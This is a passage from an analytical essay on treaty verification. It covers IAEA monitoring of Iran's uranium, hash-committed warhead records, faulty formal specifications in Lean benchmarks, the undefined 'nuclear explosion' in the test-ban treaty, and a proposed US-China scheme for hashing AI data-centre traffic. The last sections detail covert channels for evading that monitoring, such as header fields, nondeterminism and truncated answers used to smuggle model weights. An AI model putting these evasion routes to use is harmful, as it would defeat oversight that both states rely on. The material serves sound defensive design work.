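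The second break concerned the enriched uranium. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, dated 4 June 2026, Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of that and estimated the rest. It now says it cannot provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

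Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for renewed inspections in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement terminated that November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution about the country. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels but did not get access. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month.

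The dispute was no closer to a settlement in November 2026. Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium "for a year and a half", and that no technical obstacle kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In September, the board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

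Iran says inspections can't resume while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also wants assurances that the agency will keep what it learns confidential, because the United States is offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. The concern has substance, since a list of where the uranium is would help bombers as much as inspectors. But the agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances, and Iran's reasons for refusing access are not evidence of where the uranium is.

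Associated Press still reports that Iran "maintains" 440.9 kilograms, but this is an estimate for a single day in June 2025. If Iran had issued a certificate that day for the total of its signed weight readings, a checker would still accept it now. According to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the IAEA can't draw any conclusion for 2025 about the material Iran had declared at several facilities.

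Even with full access tomorrow, inspectors might not be able to account for the whole stock. If they found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the rest could have been buried under rubble, scattered by the bombing, or moved by Iran to a secret site. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the whole stock could be enough for as many as ten nuclear bombs, so the missing 40.9 kilograms would be nearly enough for one. The agency now has to reconstruct a year and a half that includes two bombing campaigns, whereas monthly inspections would have left it only a few weeks to explain.

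### Records that nobody has altered

If physical custody is this fragile, a state might offer its records instead. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever the warhead moves or changes status, its owner adds an entry to the passport and gives the other state a commitment, a kind of hash that hides the entry's contents. Each commitment builds on the one before, so the owner can't rewrite the warhead's history. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the change obeys the treaty, for example that the warhead hasn't gone to a forbidden location. The design combines an American and a Russian hash standard and stays secure as long as either does.

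Suppose the host records on 3 March that warhead 17 is at depot A, when it is on a lorry to depot B. The hash will prove for decades that the host made this entry by 3 March and hasn't changed it since, but not that the entry is true. A signature on a seismic reading shows which instrument produced the number, but a hash doesn't identify the source of an entry, because anyone can compute the hash of any text.

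Perry concedes that every such system depends on accurate underlying data and proposes to take them from the databases that both countries already use to manage their warheads. A state has good reason to keep its own database accurate, since an error could mean losing track of a nuclear weapon. This argument is convincing for the database but less so for the data the host shares from it. A cheating host could keep accurate records for itself and share a copy in which it had changed only the few entries it wanted to hide. Perry replies that foreign satellites and intercepted signals might expose the difference.

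The commitments make false entries more likely to be exposed, because the host has to commit to every entry before it knows which ones the monitor will check. If five of 100 entries are false and the monitor picks 20 at random to check on site, it has about a two in three chance of picking at least one false entry. Without commitments, the host could correct any false entries among those 20 before the inspection. But to check an entry on site, an inspector has to establish that the object at depot A is warhead 17, which again requires a tag, a seal and a trustworthy reference.

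Custody and records also cover only what the host has declared. A host could let inspectors match every declared warhead to a genuine reference, keep every seal intact, and still have 50 more warheads in an undeclared bunker. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA says it can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material until Iran applies the protocol again. Even a declaration may not be enough to find a site. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

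## Who decides what the certified statement means?

A host can supply authentic, accurate and complete readings of the right object and still prove the wrong thing if the specification doesn't match the obligation. That match is the last of the six premises, and no sensor or seal can guarantee it. Specifications often go wrong even in mathematics, where people who translate a theorem into formal language nearly always want the two versions to mean the same thing.

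### Proving the wrong theorem

In January 2026, AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, quickly proved an inequality for a Lean project on prime numbers. Someone then pointed out that it was the wrong inequality. The intended formula contained *n*^(3/2), but Lean treated 3 and 2 as whole numbers and dropped the remainder when dividing, so 3/2 became 1 and *n*^(3/2) became *n*. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) says the fault was probably his, because he hadn't read an AI assistant's translation closely enough. He approved a correction and asked for a proof of the intended inequality.

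Tao adds that someone would have found the mistake anyway when they tried to use the result, provided that the project's final theorems were stated correctly. A treaty certificate doesn't have this protection, because it is itself a final theorem and nobody builds on it afterwards.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such mistakes in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to measure how well AI proves theorems. Counting copies and revised versions, they examined 13 collections with about 10,000 problems. Their automated checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the checks proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its assumptions.

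They warn against reading these counts as error rates. Most of the findings are only suspicions, such as a division where the check couldn't confirm that the divisor is never zero. Two of the collections contain the same translations in a different order, so 74 findings count twice. Half of the 398 proven faults come from one collection, which declared 199 statements to be axioms, so a prover could cite them without proving them.

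A faulty statement can also be impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such problems by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the faulty versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In a treaty, such a fault would leave an honest host unable to produce a certificate, so the host would complain and both sides would soon find the mistake. A host has less reason to complain about a specification that is too easy to satisfy.

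### Assumptions that contradict each other

A specification is easiest to satisfy when its assumptions contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from CombiBench, a collection of problems about counting and arrangement. The problem concerns an endless repeating string of the letters *a* and *b*. A period of the string is a number of places you can shift it without changing it, and *N* is the smallest period. The Lean version expressed this by assuming that no number below *N* is a period. But zero is below *N*, and shifting a string by zero places never changes it, so the assumptions implied both that zero is a period and that it isn't.

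Any statement follows from such a contradictory pair, even that the plant in the invented treaty stayed under its limit. Since zero is a period, either zero is a period or the plant stayed under its limit. But zero is not a period, so the plant must have stayed under its limit. This reasoning is valid, so Lean's kernel is right to accept it, unlike the false proofs that exploited the kernel's bugs. The assumption should have covered only the numbers between zero and *N*, and the maintainers of CombiBench have since corrected the problem.

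Logicians call a statement vacuous if it is true only because nothing can meet its conditions. A drafter could easily put one in the plant treaty by writing the specification as "if *d* contains a signed reading for each of the 31 days of June, then the readings total no more than 1,000". June has 30 days, so no set of readings meets the condition, and the statement is true however much the plant processes. A host that processed 5,000 units could still get a certificate that a sound checker accepts.

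### Ways to check a specification

A direct test for vacuity is to look for a contradiction among the assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes another test, which takes a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

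Mei and Douglas developed this vacuity test while translating a reference library of mathematical functions into Lean. They also use back-translation, in which one AI model turns the Lean statement back into English without seeing any comments, and a second model compares the result with the original. Back-translation missed a mistake in a theorem about an infinite set of complex numbers. The library lists these numbers by their distance from zero, but the Lean version listed them by their real part. No complete list in that order exists, so the theorem was vacuous. Every AI judge they tried accepted the translation, and only the vacuity test caught the error.

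A third check is to test the specification with sample values. In another collection, this exposed a false statement after every AI judge had passed it. The statement was a faithful translation of a source that was itself wrong, and comparing a specification with its source can't reveal a mistake in the source. Such a comparison would also miss the error in a treaty text that limited output by calendar month when the negotiators meant any thirty-day period.

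Statements that pass all these checks are wrong much less often than those accepted by a single AI judge. In a test on 471 statements, some with deliberate errors, 105 passed every check, of which 5 were wrong, or 4.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 judging alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong, or 15.7 per cent. But the combined checks also rejected 45 per cent of the correct statements, which experts or other AI agents would then have to review. They also miss some kinds of error, since sampling can overlook a few exceptional values and the placeholder test needs a finished proof.

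A more aggressive approach is to ask someone to break the specification. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, October 2026) presents a geometry proof with a partial Lean version of about 240,000 lines. At one stage, the Lean version assumed 48 results from earlier papers. The team told an AI agent to spend several hours trying either to refute one of these or to prove a stronger theorem that the team believed was out of reach. A proof of the stronger theorem would probably have meant that the assumptions were contradictory. The agent didn't prove that theorem, but it found that two of the 48 assumptions were wrong. One was a faithful translation of a false statement in a published paper, and the other didn't match its source.

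Daura Serrano and colleagues still don't claim to have ruled out vacuity. Their Lean version contains about 500 new definitions, and they estimate from a sample of 50 that 40 to 50 of the 500 would take significant work to verify. They also haven't constructed an example of the geometric objects the theorem describes, which would prove that such objects can exist under their definitions.

Examples would be easier to supply for a treaty. The host and the monitor could each invent readings, some for a plant that clearly complies and some for one that clearly doesn't, and run the specification on all of them. The specification that gives June 31 days would wrongly pass a plant with an output of 5,000 units, and the drafters would see their mistake at once.

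In mathematics, people who find a fault usually report it, but a state that finds a gap in its own favour may keep quiet until it can use it. Each state would therefore need to have its own experts and AI agents search the specification for gaps, without relying on the other's report. All of these checks compare the formal statement with something the drafters already agree on, such as a source text or a set of clear examples, so they can't determine what the drafters should write if the two states want different things.

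### What is a nuclear explosion?

In Article I of the test-ban treaty, each state promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The missing definition makes no difference for a bomb that destroys a city, but it matters for weapons laboratories' experiments that release very small amounts of nuclear energy.

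In these experiments, conventional explosives compress a piece of plutonium or uranium. Some atoms split, and the neutrons they release may split others. The average number of further fissions each fission causes is called *k*. If *k* stays below 1, the experiment is subcritical and the chain reaction dies out. With *k* at 0.9, each initial fission leads to about ten in total, so even a subcritical experiment releases a little nuclear energy. If *k* rises above 1, the experiment is supercritical and the reaction grows until the material flies apart. A hydronuclear experiment is supercritical, but its designers keep the energy release very small.

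The five recognised nuclear powers argued about such experiments while negotiating the treaty. Schneider (2026) reports in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* that the Pentagon favoured a limit of 500 tons in 1993. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that by the summer of 1995 the five were deadlocked over what yields to permit. China rejected an American definition of "zero" that allowed yields of up to four pounds of TNT. On 10 August, France dropped its demand for a threshold and endorsed the wording now in Article I. The next day, President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

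None of this put a definition into the treaty. According to the US government's analysis of the text, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, American negotiators had decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and "probably would be problematic". The analysis doesn't say what the problem would have been. It says the treaty bans only nuclear explosions, not every activity that releases nuclear energy. Clinton sent the analysis to the Senate with the treaty in September 1997 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Treaty Document 105-28*, 1997). It is good evidence of how the United States understood the treaty, but Russia and China didn't sign the analysis.

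The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the US State Department interprets the treaty as banning every test that produces a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction." Subcritical experiments remain legal. France and the United Kingdom interpret the treaty the same way.

The United States accuses Russia of violating this standard. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a US think tank that takes a hard line on Russia, quotes a 2020 report in which the State Department concluded that Russia had done weapons-related experiments that "created nuclear yield". In the same report, the department acknowledged that the United States didn't know how many supercritical experiments, "if any", Russia had done in 2019. The Biden administration repeated the accusation in 2022.

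After President Trump ordered a resumption of testing in October 2025, Vladimir Putin told his security council that Russia had always strictly observed its obligations under the treaty. In September 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Moscow was still observing its voluntary moratorium, according to RT's *МИД* (2026). The same month, the diplomat Grigory Berdennikov said that Russia would not be the first to break it, according to Sputnik Serbia's *Јасна порука Москве* (2026). All these statements assume that Russia hasn't already broken the moratorium, but in these reports none of the three speakers says what would count as a test.

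Some evidence suggests that Russian officials once read the treaty more loosely. Schneider quotes a declassified CIA report from 1999, in which Viktor Mikhaylov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, and other Russian officials described hydronuclear experiments as a way to continue designing warheads within the treaty's limits. Schneider adds that the Russian definition of a nuclear test is "apparently" a release of one ton. This is weaker evidence, because his source is a history of Soviet tests between 1955 and 1990, and the figure may be a rule for counting those tests. Schneider also favours new American tests, which gives him a reason to emphasise Russian ones.

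Others think the meaning is clear. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, holds that the negotiators agreed on the supercritical standard and cites State Department fact sheets. The Arms Control Association also concludes from the negotiating record that the ban covers all nuclear explosions, in line with Clinton's proposal. The public announcements of August 1995 support this reading, since Russia almost certainly knew that France and the United States had given up on a threshold. If this reading is right, Russia and the United States disagree mainly about what Russia has done. But the agreed meaning would be easier to establish if the treaty text stated it.

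The law doesn't settle the question either. The treaty still isn't in force, so its means of resolving doubts aren't available, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*). For now, the nuclear powers' restraint rests largely on moratoria that each announced and can interpret for itself.

### One experiment, two valid certificates

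Suppose two states write these readings as formal specifications. The first counts a test as a violation if *k* exceeds 1 at any moment, and the second if the test's nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of one tonne of TNT. A third could use the four-pound limit (about 1.8 kilograms) that China rejected. The table applies all three specifications to four invented experiments.

| Experiment | Supercritical standard | Four-pound limit | One-tonne limit |
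|---|---|---|---|
| *k* never exceeds 0.9 | complies | complies | complies |
| Supercritical, 1 kilogram | violates | complies | complies |
| Supercritical, 100 kilograms | violates | violates | complies |
| Supercritical, 10 tonnes | violates | violates | violates |

The host could use the signed data from the one-kilogram experiment to certify that it had complied with the one-tonne limit. The monitor could use the same data to certify that the host had violated the supercritical standard. Each side's checker would accept both certificates because both statements are true.

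The physical difference between the definitions is small. If every fission caused two more, a chain reaction that began with one fission would release the energy of a kilogram of TNT after about 57 doublings, and of a tonne after ten more. All four experiments are far too small for the test-ban network to identify.

Even the strictest definition, the American one, needs more work before a computer could apply it, so a state can't avoid the problem by choosing it. The US analysis of Article I lists experiments with fast burst reactors among the activities that the treaty allows. These reactors go supercritical (*k* above 1) for a fraction of a second, and an ordinary power reactor also goes slightly above *k* = 1 whenever its operators raise the power. A specification that banned every *k* above 1 would therefore ban activities that the United States has told its own Senate are legal. The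 State Department's wording avoids this by referring to a "test", so the drafters of the formal version would have to define that word too.

Choosing an instrument can mean choosing a definition. Rusten proposes that the nuclear powers jointly develop equipment for their test sites that measures neutrons and shows whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The equipment would be very useful to states that accept the American standard, but a state that believed in a one-tonne limit could accept every reading and still deny that it had broken its promise.

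### Who possessed the SS-23s?

A dispute over a treaty's words can also begin with objects that one side didn't know existed. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate several types of missile, including the Soviet SS-23, and banned them from possessing any afterwards. In 1990, East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own. Paula DeSutter, who led the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that this was how the United States first learned of SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

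None of the three countries was a party to the treaty, so whether the Soviet Union had broken it depended on whether the Soviets still "possessed" the missiles. The United States obtained documents about when the Soviet Union had given them away. In February 1991, the US government reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith by not mentioning the missiles. But DeSutter points out that this finding didn't settle who possessed them.

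A formal specification would have had to define possession, which could mean at least three things. If it means legal ownership, transfer papers from before the treaty would clear the Soviet Union. If it means physical custody, the location of the missiles and the nationality of their crews would matter. If it means control, what matters is who could have decided to fire them. American investigators later found that each missile had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead. None of the three countries had nuclear warheads, which suggests that the missiles' nuclear role depended on Moscow but does not establish who owned them.

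Suppose the Soviet Union had supplied a complete, signed list of the missiles in its own depots and a certificate that none was an SS-23. The list would have left out nothing relevant under the first definition, but it might have left out every relevant missile under the third. The monitor can't judge whether data are complete until the two sides agree on what the data should cover.

### Mistakes, gaps and deliberate ambiguities

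These cases involve different kinds of fault. The exponent that became 1 was a translation error, the kind both sides of a treaty would want to correct. The plant treaty that limits output by calendar month has a gap that neither side foresaw. The missing definition of a nuclear explosion looks more like an ambiguity negotiators left in so that their governments could sign, although the US analysis doesn't give this as the reason.

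The SS-23 dispute falls between the last two. The wording left a gap, but only the United States had failed to foresee the problem, since the Soviet Union knew where it had sent its missiles. The United States accused the Soviet Union of bad faith for this reason.

Translating the agreed text into formal language introduces errors, but the formal language also makes them fairly easy to remove. Each state could write its own formal version, and a proof assistant could check whether each version implies the other. Mei and Douglas mention tools that already compare mathematical statements this way. If one team got an exponent wrong, the other would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so the comparison would fail and show them where to look.

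The same comparison can expose a gap if the two teams happen to fill it differently. One team might total the plant's output by calendar month and the other over any thirty days. The output of 1,800 units in thirty days would satisfy one version and violate the other. But the comparison won't help if both teams copy the calendar month from the treaty, or if one team notices the gap but doesn't report it.

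Formal language can also create gaps that ordinary words don't have. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty considered listing the places where explosions would be illegal: the atmosphere, outer space, underwater and underground. They left the list out, which avoided confusion about possible loopholes, according to the US analysis. "Any nuclear explosion" covers places nobody thought of. A formal specification has to say what its variables range over, so its drafters would have to consider what they had left out.

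The comparison may cause a problem when the ambiguity is deliberate. If Russia's version of Article I had a one-tonne limit and America's had the supercritical standard, the proof assistant would show that they differ and could give the one-kilogram experiment as a counterexample. The negotiators could then no longer sign a shared text while giving their governments different accounts of what it means.

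One reply is that this would be a gain, because a disagreement is easier to resolve before anyone has accused anyone of cheating. DeSutter similarly argues that effective verification needs clear definitions of all terms, since obligations that seem clear to the negotiators may turn out not to be. The history of the test ban gives her some support. RFE/RL reports that by February 2026 the US official Christopher Yeaw was saying that Washington would not keep to a strict zero-yield policy if its competitors continued tests that produced a yield. In November, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that Russia would respond if other countries resumed testing, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия примет меры при возобновления ядерных испытаний, заявил Ульянов* (2026). Each government can now present its own tests as a reply to the other's, partly because they have no agreed record of what counts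 as a test.

The events of 1995 can support either side of this argument. When the five powers argued openly about numbers, two of them moved to a complete ban, which was stricter than any threshold they had discussed. That suggests that exposing a disagreement can improve a treaty. But they reached this result by dropping the numbers, and a demand for an exact definition might have restarted the argument. Although the signed treaty is vague, it led to a worldwide monitoring network, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. A failed negotiation might not have produced the network or this restraint in testing.

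States could add a third answer, "undecided", to the specification. Subcritical experiments would count as compliant, explosions above a tonne as violations, and everything in between as undecided and left to a joint commission. Both sides could sign this without giving up their own reading, and they would at least know how large their disagreement was. But a host would know exactly which experiments it could run without a certificate ever proving a violation. A government would also find it harder to tell its own legislature that the treaty banned everything. Clinton could promise "a true zero yield ban" in 1995 because no official table listed any experiments as undecided.

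For the test ban, a list of undecided cases would probably still have been better than silence, if the negotiators could have added it without reopening the main text. Laboratories would have learned little from the list because they already knew where the grey area was, but it would have given diplomats a reason to discuss those cases before the accusations began. The United States, Russia and China signed the treaty thirty years ago, and Rusten now recommends that they hold private talks on how each interprets its moratorium.

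## What would two states have to trust in a certificate about AI development?

An agreement on AI would need definitions too, and governments have barely begun to discuss them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents have since agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, but that neither side has explained how this will work.

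Researchers have made more progress on narrower promises. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn the goals of such agreements into checkable claims, such as "this data centre ran only the declared workloads". A workload is a job for the AI chips, like training a model or using a trained model to answer questions (inference).

### From the cable to the hash

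A host that ran a secret job in a declared data centre would normally want to take the result elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes putting a device on every network link between the data centre and the outside world to compute hashes of all traffic in both directions. The monitor keeps the hashes and the host keeps the original data. Later, the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the originals for checking.

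Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot. The data centre decrypts it and passes it through the device to the AI chips. The answer comes back through the device in small packets of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The device first cleans the packets' headers. Some header fields can hold almost any number, so a host could use them to smuggle data out. Choosing between port 5000 and port 5001, for example, sends one bit, and at 1,000 connections a second that is about 10 megabytes a day. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, as in Desmedt's signature scheme, so neither controls them.

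The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message. It then hashes their contents in groups of an agreed size. If each hash covered a single token, the monitor could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and read all the host's answers by looking up their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing 100 packets together makes this kind of guessing infeasible.

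Storing the originals is affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of output would fill at most 1,260 petabytes, or about 45,000 large hard drives. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

### How each side watches the other's device

The monitor supplies the processor that computes the hashes because it wouldn't trust hashes from the host's own machine. But the monitor's processor could then read the host's secrets, so the host needs to know exactly what the processor sends out.

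The solution is a passive optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. The hashes leave on a dedicated fibre, and the splitter gives the host the same light that goes towards the monitor. The host computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with those the processor sent, so it will see if the processor sends anything else.

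The processor could still hide a message in the timing or shape of the light pulses, so the host adds a device that receives the hashes and resends them as fresh pulses at regular intervals. This device could change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the monitor's processor for comparison.

As with Simmons's chained signatures, only one state needs to trust each processor. The parts that both states must trust are simple ones, such as splitters and one-way optical links. Both states can examine a splitter under a microscope, but nobody has a reliable way to show that a chip contains no hidden fault. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

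Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the device yet. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The hardware company Amodo is running a related pilot, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps (devices that copy traffic from a cable) with re-running workloads on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks such systems and publishes the results, including the failures.

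### From challenge to verdict

The monitor can't simply read the originals it asks for, because they may contain customers' data or parts of a secret model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected checking them to require a data centre whose computers both states trusted, which they called "a tall order". Cankaya's working paper proposes a secure room inside the host's data centre, cut off from all other networks, with at least three small groups of computers. The host, the monitor and a third party would each trust a different group.

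1. The monitor sends its challenge into the room over a one-way link.
2. The host supplies the original traffic, a list of what it claims the traffic contained, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each group of computers hashes the traffic and compares the result with the hashes on record.
4. Each group repeats the computation and compares its output with what left the building.
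5. Each group tests whether the workload obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
6. The groups compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room over a split fibre, so both states receive the same message.

Suppose the host smuggles out part of a secret model and declares the packets to be a chatbot's answers. If the host supplies the true packets, the hashes will match, but the approved chatbot won't produce those packets when the computers re-run it. If the host supplies real chatbot answers instead, the hashes won't match.

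The original traffic and settings serve as the certificate, and each group of computers serves as a checker, though a far larger one than LEDA's 26-line checker. Cankaya keeps the trusted part small by using fast, untrusted AI chips for the heavy computation. A simple trusted computer gives these chips the inputs but not the host's claimed output, so a sabotaged chip can't just copy the expected answer.

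### How many challenges are enough?

If the host misreports a share *p* of its records, a random challenge misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* challenges catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, the chance that at least one of 3,200 challenges hits a false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. This doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a larger data centre doesn't need more challenges for the same chance.

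But 0.1 per cent of a large data centre's traffic is a lot of data. By the figures used for the storage estimate, 100,000 chips send out about 3,460 terabytes a day, so 0.1 per cent is 3.5 terabytes. A large AI model might take up one terabyte, or 0.03 per cent of a day's traffic. If the host smuggled one out in a day, 3,200 challenges on that day's records would have about a 60 per cent chance of catching it. If the monitor spread those challenges over a month's records, the chance would fall to 3 per cent, and raising it to 96 per cent would take about 330,000 challenges. These figures assume a very wasteful data format. With a more compact one, the stolen model would be a larger share of the traffic and easier to catch.

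Cankaya argues that the monitor still has the advantage, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to succeed every time. However, as with proof checkers, the state can practise privately on a copy of the monitoring system until it finds a method that works.

### What could still leave unnoticed

Step 4 works best if the computers can repeat a computation exactly. AI chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally lead the model to output a different word. If the computers in the secure room have to tolerate such differences, the host can hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can be hidden this way. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in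 under three days without falsifying any records. This worst case assumes that the host controls every output and runs every chip at full capacity.

Exact repetition would remove this loophole, but it would require the host to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a large model's output exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

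The host could also leak data by cutting answers short and blaming hardware failures. A data centre with 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected failures a day, and the point at which each answer breaks off can carry about 13 bits. That adds up to roughly 1,000 bits a day, too little to move a model but enough for a password or a short sentence. If a secret job has a very short result, monitoring the data that leaves the data centre may not be enough, and the monitor also needs evidence of how busy the chips were. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current flowing into an H200. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be hard to identify workloads from power use alone if a state was trying to disguise them.

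### What the design takes for granted

The design depends on several things that hashes can't establish:

- Guards and sensors have to make sure that nothing leaves the building by another route. People could carry out storage devices, and the chips could send signals by radio, sound or the power lines.
- Inspectors have to confirm that every outside cable runs through the device and that the splitters and one-way links are genuine. They can take random samples to a laboratory.
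- The monitor has to know where the host's other AI chips are.
- The host's computations have to be repeatable, and the host has to keep the originals for as long as the agreement requires.
- The states have to agree on which workloads are allowed. Cankaya and colleagues leave this question to the negotiators.

The secure room needs even stricter guarding than the rest of the building. Cankaya tolerates a small leak from the host's chips, since a few bits can't contain a model. But the monitor's computers in the secure room handle the host's secrets directly, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

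### Chips in other buildings

Even a perfect record of one data centre doesn't cover chips elsewhere, which is the same problem of completeness that undeclared warheads pose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips.

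Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them can do 10²⁵ in about a month. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than this amount of computing has "high impact capabilities", so a site at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect could train such a model.

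Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. This is sensible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each new chip and check that it reaches a declared site. However, this wouldn't find chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these hidden chips to become the weakest point if better methods let a host do dangerous work with fewer chips.

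### Cheating or a fault?

If the host answers a challenge and the hash doesn't match, the host may have replaced the original, or a cosmic ray may have flipped one bit in its storage. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the monitor treats every fault as a violation, but a cheating host will always have an excuse if the monitor accepts every claim of a fault.

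For example, suppose accidental faults spoil one record in a million. A monitor that makes 3,200 challenges a day will find about 1.2 spoiled records a year at each data centre. Across 100 data centres, that is about one false alarm every three days. If a host deliberately falsified another one in a million records at a single data centre, the yearly average there would rise from 1.2 to 2.3, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Yet on the traffic figures above, the host could send out 3.5 gigabytes a day, or a one-terabyte model in less than ten months. More challenges would make the difference easier to detect but would also turn up more faults to investigate.

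The host can prove that some faults were innocent. If a single bit flipped in a group of 100 small packets, a computer can try reversing each of the roughly 160,000 bits until the hash matches. The host also compares every hash with its own as the hash leaves the building, so it can report a faulty hash processor the same day. Its explanation is less credible if it comes only after a challenge.

A failure to reproduce the output is harder to explain, because the host may have recorded the wrong settings by mistake. The three groups of computers may also disagree, perhaps because one is faulty or sabotaged. The monitor could also cause disagreements on purpose, since a blocked verdict can reveal one bit about the host's data. Cankaya therefore wants the states to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

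The two states would also need a procedure for suspicious results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a request for clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

Even proof of cheating may not show who was responsible. A cloud company's customer could have broken the rules without the company's knowledge, or the company could have broken them without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report violations, so that failing to report one suggests complicity. But a guilty government could report a company as a scapegoat once it expected to be caught, so a report would be stronger evidence that the government was not complicit if it came before the monitor's challenge.

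### Other sources of evidence

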